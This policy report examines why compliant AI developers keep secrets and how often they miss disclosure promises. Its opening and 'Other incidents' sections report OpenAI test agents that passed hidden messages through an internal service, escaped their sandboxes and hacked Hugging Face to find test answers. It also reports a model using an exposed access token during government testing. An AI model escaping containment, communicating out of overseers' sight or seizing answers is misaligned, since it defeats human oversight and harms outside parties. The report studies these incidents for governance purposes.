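OpenAI ran copies of the model as agents that could carry out long tasks using software tools. Each was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no general internet access, but they could reach an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another in this service. They then found that they could use its flaws to reach the internet.

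In July, OpenAI gave the agents ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents looked for the answers online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Internal Model 1 carried out most of this activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
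| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | No disclosure |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access | No disclosure |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident but misses the wider significance | No disclosure |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No disclosure |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not yet connected its models to the attack | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an AI agent |
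| 21 July | OpenAI has traced the attack to its own tests | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI explains that it never meant to release the main model |
| 26 August | OpenAI completes its report | OpenAI publishes a detailed account, including the warning signs in May |

Ten weeks passed between the first message and OpenAI's first public statement about the attack. For the last five days, outsiders knew about the break-in but not whose model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either until 20 July, so it can't have been trying to conceal its role before then. A developer under an agreement might likewise fail to report something because its staff didn't understand what they were seeing.

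OpenAI (2026) first called the model a "pre-release model", which suggests a product that would eventually have had a system card, but a week later described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. The August account compares the prototype's scale to GPT-5.6 Sol's, but OpenAI no longer publishes the training compute of its largest models, so readers can't tell from the comparison whether the prototype would have exceeded a cap.

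OpenAI began several research models of this kind within two months. Unannounced models are therefore ordinary, and an observer who discovered one would need to know how large its training run was before suspecting a violation.

In its account, OpenAI candidly admits that staff saw warning signs in May and that it did not run its usual reasoning monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company also says it has put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That would be an important commitment under an agreement, but the public cannot check it.

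OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate independently. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. They agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Their report is useful evidence about what the agents did, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to learn what the company knew and when.

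### Other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents that became public that summer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that on 20 July OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after the Hugging Face announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

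The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others. Anthropic and Meta may have searched their own records after reading OpenAI's announcement, or may have felt safer disclosing once a rival had gone first. Either way, the baseline for what peer companies disclose about incidents changed within a few days.

When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers known to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. KQED notes that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not mean that they had had no incidents. They might have had none, failed to detect them, or chosen not to disclose them. Ranking developers by their number of public incidents would therefore favor those that monitor their models least.

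A California official told legislators that the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Arnold and Llerena think the state's definition leaves some room for doubt. They also point out the more basic problem that officials may need the details of an incident to decide whether a company has to report it.

### What governments see

Developers give governments some information that the public gets later or not at all. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. An outsider who didn't know about the request might have read the slow launch as unusual secrecy.

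Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models. OpenAI reports that, during one set of cyberattack exercises, the institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions. The model used an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed online, and it made a server inside its test environment reachable from the public internet. OpenAI published these findings, but the public can't tell how many other government findings remain confidential.

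Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers file them through a confidential portal. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts both these summaries and incident reports from California's public records act.

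The summaries could reveal a good deal about models the public has never heard of, but they have limits as a source for a verification body. The duty concerns the risks of using a model, so the state may not learn about one that is still in training. It also covers "any assessment" the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to do less risk assessment when a reporting duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

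Confidentiality also makes it hard to know whether the channel works. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If she can't tell, another country's government has little chance of finding out.

The federal government is also secretive about its AI testing arrangements. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The two sides reached an agreement in September 2026, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders would struggle to tell what a participating developer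 had agreed to provide or whether it had stopped providing it.

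## Why do developers that follow the rules keep secrets?

When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it gave two reasons: competition and the safety implications of large models. Neither implies that it had broken a rule. Law-abiding developers have other reasons to keep secrets, such as copyright lawsuits, the risk of theft and the rules on selling shares. Each reason explains hiding certain things from certain people, usually for a limited time. If a developer's refusal to disclose something fits none of these patterns, somebody should ask why.

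### Competition and the xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI has explained the competitive motive in unusual detail, because it is suing California to keep information about its training data secret. The law it is challenging, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size (a range is enough), whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer cleaned the data and why.

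xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, so a developer gains an edge by finding sources its rivals lack. A company building a legal model, for example, might collect lawyers' briefs as well as the text on the courts' own websites. If xAI named its sources, rivals would immediately acquire the ones they were missing. The sizes would help them find gaps in their own data, and the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thinks improves a model most.

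The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. Publication destroys a secret, so xAI says California would be taking its property outright. Even if that argument fails, xAI says, the law interferes too heavily with investments it began in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill. It also argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, and is so vague that a company can't tell whether its summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

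On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

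xAI came closest to winning on compelled speech. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and California therefore faced a less demanding test. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he saw a "distinct possibility" of xAI winning this claim, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. He was less impressed by the complaint about vagueness, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

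Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later. The appeal concerns only temporary relief. The duty to publish remains in force, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case. xAI now argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, while California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

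California has the stronger argument in that exchange so far. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a valuable new way of filtering. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary names only broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data. xAI posted a similarly broad summary the day after it sued, so it differs from its peers in going to court, but not obviously in withholding more than they do.

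AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose training compute, so the case won't settle whether it is a trade secret. But a developer that hides the size of its datasets from rivals also makes its compute harder to estimate, whether or not it intends to.

Developers have a competitive reason to hide the compute figure itself. A rival that knew a model's performance and compute could judge how efficient the developer's methods were. That knowledge should lose value quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a rival can match a two-year-old model with about a ninth of the compute. Competition therefore explains silence about new models much better than silence about models retired years ago.

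Employees can also take secrets to a competitor. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in August. In its California motion, xAI says it gives employees access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project requires. An engineer at a compliant company may therefore not know what went into a model, so one employee's ignorance is weak evidence of non-cooperation.

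### Would xAI answer a regulator?

xAI objects to AB 2013 partly because the law has no way to mark information as confidential. A duty to report privately to a regulator would largely meet that objection, since rivals couldn't see the information and copy it. Hattingh also thinks disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest in the information.

But xAI has made a broader claim in a Supreme Court case about Oregon's drug-pricing law. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) acknowledges that the government may well want to know how AI companies train their models, but asserts a constitutional right not to tell it. The brief calls the training process the "secret sauce" behind xAI's models. A company that holds this view might refuse even a confidential request on principle.

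A court might not uphold such a refusal. According to PPC Land, Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government, and said the strictest test usually applies to the first kind. A confidential reporting duty may therefore be easier to defend than AB 2013.

### Does competition force developers to be secretive?

Developers can choose to be open even when they face strong competition. IBM and Writer both sell AI to businesses in competition with much larger companies, yet they were the only two developers in the 2025 Transparency Index to disclose the compute used for their final training runs. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's openness depends mostly on how much priority it gives to transparency,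 because pressure on the whole industry would have produced more similar scores. They also found that companies selling mainly to businesses were consistently more open, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy.

Neither company trains models at the leading edge. OpenAI probably has little to learn from how IBM built a much smaller model, so IBM gives up much less by publishing than OpenAI would. IBM's openness therefore doesn't make OpenAI's silence suspicious.

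Competition makes secrecy attractive to frontier developers, but it doesn't force them to keep secrets. Developers behind the frontier can be secretive too. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero for disclosing how they built their models, and AI21 Labs, which sells to businesses, disclosed a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but not in 2025. Closer to the frontier, Meta still chose to publish the chip-hours for Llama 4. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek also give away model weights, which are far more useful to a competitor than a compute total.

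### Copyright lawsuits

Authors, artists and publishers have sued developers for training models on their work without permission. Anthropic settled one of these cases for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues mention. A developer that lists its sources makes it easier for others to sue. Orr argues that litigation has encouraged companies to be opaque about what their datasets contain and how they made them.

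Meta's disclosures about its training data show how suspicious secrecy can look. At a hearing in September 2026, plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The remark is not a finding that Meta hid anything. If Meta did, the likely reason would be the cost of losing a copyright case, which has nothing to do with the size of a training run.

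Developers in these lawsuits can reveal data without publishing it. xAI points to court orders that keep AI training data confidential, including one in a case against OpenAI. A developer that can show its data to an opponent's lawyers under such an order will struggle to argue that no confidential arrangement could be safe enough.

Fear of copyright suits explains why a developer hides its data sources for as long as somebody might sue over them. It may even explain why the developer hides them from a regulator, if plaintiffs could get the regulator's files through a court. But it doesn't explain why a developer would refuse to tell a regulator bound to confidentiality how many operations a training run took, because nobody can work out from that number whose work the developer used.

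### Theft, copying and dangerous results

A thief who takes a model's weights avoids the cost of training and can try to remove the safeguards, so a developer has good reason to hide the weights, where it stores them and how it protects them. xAI describes similar precautions for its datasets, including security alerts, simulated breaches and storage locations that it reveals only to staff who need access.

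The risk of theft also justifies some secrecy towards inspectors, because every extra login or copy of the weights gives a thief another way to steal them. This justification lasts as long as the weights are worth stealing. A compliant developer might reasonably refuse to let an inspector take the weights off site. It would have much less reason to refuse a supervised examination on site, or to withhold a compute total, which would be of very little use to a thief.

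A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. A developer worried about distillation might hide the model's full written reasoning, limit how many questions each customer can ask, and keep its methods of detecting copying secret. These measures are aimed at customers and rivals, and may last until the developer has a better model to protect. But the risk of distillation gives the developer no reason to conceal from a regulator when a training run began or how many chips it used.

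Some test results are dangerous to publish. If a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, a full report could help criminals exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it. Instructions for making a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer. In both cases the developer can publish the overall result and withhold the details, so the danger rarely explains why a developer won't say whether it ran a test. The danger is also a reason to tell the government more, because officials may need the details to prepare. OpenAI, for example, showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it.

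### Liability and share sales

A developer may worry that lawyers will use its internal test results to show that it knew about a danger before an accident. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI includes internal analysis of a product's flaws among the things outsiders may want to know about a company. It expects many companies to prefer silence on such matters, though it cites public opinion, not lawsuits, as the reason.

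Fear of liability would lead a developer to hide bad news, such as failed tests, incidents and warnings from staff, for as long as anyone could bring a claim. It would also hide this news from regulators, which may be able to punish the company or pass the evidence to someone who can. An observer would find this secrecy hard to interpret, because a developer that had broken a compute cap would want to hide some of the same documents. But a compliant developer that feared punishment for breaking the cap would have a reason to disclose its compute total, since the figure would help to clear it.

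Developers that plan to sell shares may also keep quiet, though for a shorter time, because US securities law limits how a company may promote its shares before it has filed the required documents. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The short notice cited Rule 135, which allows a company to announce a planned offering if it gives only basic facts.

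A company in this position has reason to avoid promoting its prospects in public, but it has to tell the financial regulator a great deal. The restrictions also allow technical disclosure. Anthropic published its compute snapshot and its loss curve in the months after that announcement. A share offering would be a weak reason for a developer to hide a compute figure from an AI regulator.

### Which refusals have no ordinary explanation?

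The table assumes that the regulator or verification body can keep information confidential. "None" marks a refusal that no ordinary motive explains.

| What the developer withholds | Why it might withhold this from the public | Why it might withhold this from a regulator or verification body |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Competition | None |
| Whether a large training run took place | Competition | None |
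| Data sources | Competition, copyright | Copyright, if plaintiffs could obtain the files |
| Weights | Theft, competition, danger of misuse | Theft, if inspectors take a copy |
| Full written reasoning of a model | Copying | None, for a small sample |
| Details of dangerous test results | Danger of misuse, liability | Liability |
| Financial forecasts | Share offering, competition | None |

The assumption about confidentiality matters a lot because a developer may fear that inspectors will spy for a rival country. This fear is another lawful motive for secrecy, and it could apply to every row of the table. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give it some basis, since both the United States and China would see whatever inspectors collected. But a spy would learn much less from a compute total than from training code or data, so the fear is a better reason to withhold code than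 to withhold the total.

Some compliant developers will also refuse without any of these motives. Their lawyers may reject every request out of habit, or the developers may believe, as xAI's brief suggests, that they have a right not to answer the government's questions on any subject. A developer refusing for either reason should refuse questions about its data, tests and compute alike, so neither reason explains why a developer would answer everything except the question about compute. If the developer cited copyright concerns about its training data, those wouldn't explain the refusal either, because the inspector asked only how much computation it used.

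## What have developers promised to disclose, and how often have they fallen short?

A developer with a good commercial reason to withhold information still owes it if the developer promised to publish it or a law requires it. Frontier developers have made many such promises since 2023, but they have often published late, published less than before, or argued about what a promise meant. No international training limit existed, so none of them can have been hiding a breach of one. Their record therefore gives a rough idea of how often a developer with no prohibited work to hide would still look suspicious.

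### Voluntary promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) includes a promise to publish a report for every significant new model release. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The companies did not promise to publish anything about compute or training data.

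The promise is loosely worded. It sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its report two months after a release has arguably kept its word. It also covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". That could mean the frontier of July 2023, in which case the promise covers nearly every major model since, or the frontier at the time of each release, in which case a company whose new model only matches its rivals owes no report.

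At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations made further promises, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The number of organisations later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to tell the public how they were applying it, unless that increased risk or revealed commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments. They could change their approach later, but they would have to publish their reasons.

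METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists at least eleven companies that have published a framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each company chose its own thresholds and rules about when to test, so the same conduct could break one company's framework and comply with another's. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, so a count of broken commitments would not have included them, however little they published.

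### What the law requires

California's SB 53 made some of these promises legally binding. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The law requires each large developer to follow the safety framework it writes, although the developer still chooses most of the contents.

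*California SB 53* (2025) also sets a deadline, which the White House commitments did not. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and a system card counts if it contains the required information. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*.

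New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York allows 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois has gone further and will be the first state to require independent safety audits. Neither law takes effect until January 2027.

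The European Union's AI Act is the disclosure law most relevant to a compute cap, because it requires developers to record how much compute they used for training. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 operations. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

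| Promise or law | What the developer discloses | To whom | By when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Report on tests, limitations and effects on society | Public | No deadline | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Safety framework, and reasons for changing approach | Public, with more detail for governments | Framework by February 2025 | Voluntary |
| California SB 53, public duties | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Public | Report by release; framework changes within 30 days | In force |
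| California SB 53, confidential duties | Risks of internal use, and serious incidents | State | Normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Public | By release | In force, though xAI is challenging it |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, plus the company's main owners | Public and state | Incidents within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
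| Illinois SB 315 | Safety practices and serious incidents | Public and state | Set by the Act | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, public duty | Summary of training data | Public | By release | In force, with a longer deadline for older models |
| EU AI Act, confidential duties | Technical documentation, including training compute | AI Office | On request; notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations | In force, with a longer deadline for older models |
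| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework and a report on each covered model | AI Office | By release, with limited extensions | Voluntary, for signatories |

California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models their laws cover, but neither requires developers to report how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders often can't tell whether a developer owed a report. If Sam McCandlish's upper bound on training compute for most of the Claude models released in 2026 includes all the later training that SB 53 counts, the law did not require Anthropic to publish system cards for those models. California's legislators seem to have foreseen this difficulty, since they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

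SB 53 also leaves out some serious events, such as the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had once opposed the law but later asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

More of these duties now require disclosure only to governments. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

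### Late, missing and withdrawn information

Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 but published its model card and technical report much later than expected. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing these documents, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google had labelled the first public version "experimental", so the date of the real release was open to dispute. The same delay today would probably break California law if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, because SB 53 applies as soon as a developer makes a model available to others.

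Meta fell short of its own past practice by never publishing a technical report for Llama 4, after publishing a long one for Llama 3. It did release a model card, so whether it also broke its White House promise depends on how much a "report" must contain and which frontier the promise refers to. Wan and colleagues mention that Meta had dramatically changed its organisation. The main changes came in the summer of 2025, after Llama 4's release in April, so they might explain why no report followed later but not why there was none at launch.

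In 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours for the earlier model) and estimated carbon emissions. Wan and colleagues give no reason for the change, and AI21 had not promised to keep publishing the figures.

AI21's overall score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, the third highest in the index, but an observer who tracked only compute would have thought the company was becoming more secretive. The compute it reported in 2024, 6 × 10^23 operations, was below the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If that limit had applied, the missing compute figure would have drawn attention to a company whose last known training run was within it.

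xAI signed the Seoul commitments and missed the deadline for its safety framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that the draft it published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and that a fuller version followed in August. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety policies, and it has filed a complaint against one of them. Its selection of cases is a prosecutor's, but the dates are easy to check.

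Developers have also been slow to give governments access to their models. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four developers agreed to pre-release testing of their models. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This is the closest precedent in this record for a developer delaying an inspector's access. The institute now tests frontier models, so at least some of the delay was temporary.

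### Disputes over what a promise means

In February 2026, OpenAI faced the first prominent complaint under SB 53, over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

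OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for this ability and relies on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there is no known public finding on the complaint.

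The dispute is about safeguards, and OpenAI had not concealed the facts behind it. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A developer with a vaguer report would have been harder to accuse.

xAI exposed itself to criticism in a similar way. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a model acting on its own is, if anything, more dangerous when it lies. That seems right as a point about safety, but it doesn't settle what xAI had promised.

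Another dispute, over Google's "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, did involve disclosure. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations before the launch.

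A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, so the public had been using an unannounced model for seven days. This is plausible but unproven. Even if it is correct, whether Google broke the law would depend on how much compute the model took and whether it was new or "substantially modified". SB 53 requires each developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

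### Promises that nobody can check

Companies look much worse in a count of the promises they have demonstrably kept than in these individual cases. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

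Companies scored worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia, received zero, meaning that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of secure storage, restricted access or a programme to detect insider threats. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. Some may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. Others, such as Palantir, mostly don't build models of this kind.

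Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised publication. An item missing under that commitment is therefore the closest to a broken promise to disclose. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps sell the model. OpenAI scored high overall but earned no credit for reporting its model's limitations or the uses it was suitable for.

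These scores also depend heavily on judgment. Two scorers working independently agreed on 75.6% of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and they disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments are so vague. They credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, based on the companies' published agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Another company could have briefed officials regularly without publishing an agreement and received no credit.

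### How often would an innocent developer look suspicious?

These cases give several rough measures of the false-alarm rate, the share of compliant developers that would still show a suspicious sign. The developers all count as compliant here because there was no cap to break.

| Suspicious sign | How many showed it |
|---|---|
| Had not given government testers the agreed access, April 2024 | 3 of 4 developers |
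| Wrote a Transparency Index report in 2024 but not in 2025 | 2 of the 9 companies scored in both years |
| Documented a new open model less fully than the previous one | 11 of 24 comparisons |
| Published a promised safety document late in 2025 | At least 2 of 5 frontier developers (Google and xAI) |
| Disclosed less than before or missed a promise at least once | 7 of 7 frontier developers |

The figure in the second row could be higher. Fourteen companies wrote reports in 2024, and seven of them, and no others, wrote one in 2025. Some of the seven that stopped may not have received a request, since the team changed which companies it contacted. The two companies in the table are Anthropic and Mistral, and neither had promised to take part again.

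The "5 frontier developers" are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had made the Seoul commitments. Counting Meta's missing report on Llama 4 would raise the figure to three. The last row adds Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose documentation became less detailed over several releases, according to Islam and Zaman's analysis. Anthropic counts because it stopped writing its own index report, and OpenAI because it stopped naming its compute provider.

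If the first and last rows are excluded, a reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a half of compliant developers will disclose less than expected in a given year or from one release to the next. An observer who treats any such shortfall as suspicious will probably suspect every developer within a few years.

The evidence can't support anything more precise. Two late developers out of five is 40%, but with so few, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The rows also measure different things over different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. The cases come from people who were looking for lapses, mostly at American companies that publish in English, so a Chinese developer that quietly missed a deadline set by its own government would not appear in the table.

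The table also omits failures to file confidential reports, so it can't be used to estimate with much confidence how often developers miss their obligations to regulators. That rate matters more for an agreement, because the important disclosures would go to a verification body. It may well be lower, since most of the lapses listed here carried no penalty, and a company that faces a fine or the loss of its chips will presumably take more care to meet a deadline.

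It is even harder to say how many of the departures had ordinary causes such as haste, reorganisation or ambiguous wording. Companies blamed the wording or scope of a promise in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1. Haste could explain the cases where a company published the promised document after releasing the product, as with Gemini 2.5, but no company in this record has admitted to it. No departure can be confidently traced to a reorganisation. None of the departures happened because a developer was concealing work banned by an agreement, but a developer that was doing so could offer the same excuses.

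A more specific sign, withholding a total compute figure after publishing one the year before, may be much rarer. AI21 is the only company in this record that definitely did this. But very few companies have ever published the figure, so the small number of cases doesn't show that the rate is low among those that have. Frontier developers could hardly show this sign now, because none of them disclosed the figure in 2025.

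### When a developer rewrites its promise

A developer's declared commitments work as a baseline only if they stay fixed, and Anthropic has shown how a developer can change them openly and legally. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to promise that if a model reached certain levels of capability, Anthropic would put specified safeguards in place or pause. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

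Anthropic staff explained the change publicly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked the capabilities that would trigger a slowdown, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Both explanations are believable, and competition would push an honest developer toward the same change.

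If Anthropic now trained a model past one of its old thresholds without the safeguards it had once promised, that would be a serious departure from its January 2026 policy but might not depart from its March 2026 policy at all. The change concerned what Anthropic would do, not what it would disclose, but a developer could rewrite a promise to publish compute figures in the same way.

Anthropic's other promises would have done little to stop it from dropping the pause. In Seoul, it had joined other developers in committing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Dropping the pause is in tension with that commitment, but the Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did.

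SB 53 didn't prevent it either. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If it is the only framework Anthropic has adopted for SB 53, the company could rewrite its more demanding voluntary policy without changing its legal obligations. It could also weaken the compliance framework, provided it published the new version and a justification.

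The law gives developers 30 days to publish a change to their framework. A developer could change its framework on the first of the month, release a model under the new rules on the second and publish the change on the thirtieth. For four weeks outsiders would see an apparent breach, then learn that the rule had already changed. They could also make the opposite mistake by judging a model against a framework its developer weakened after training began.

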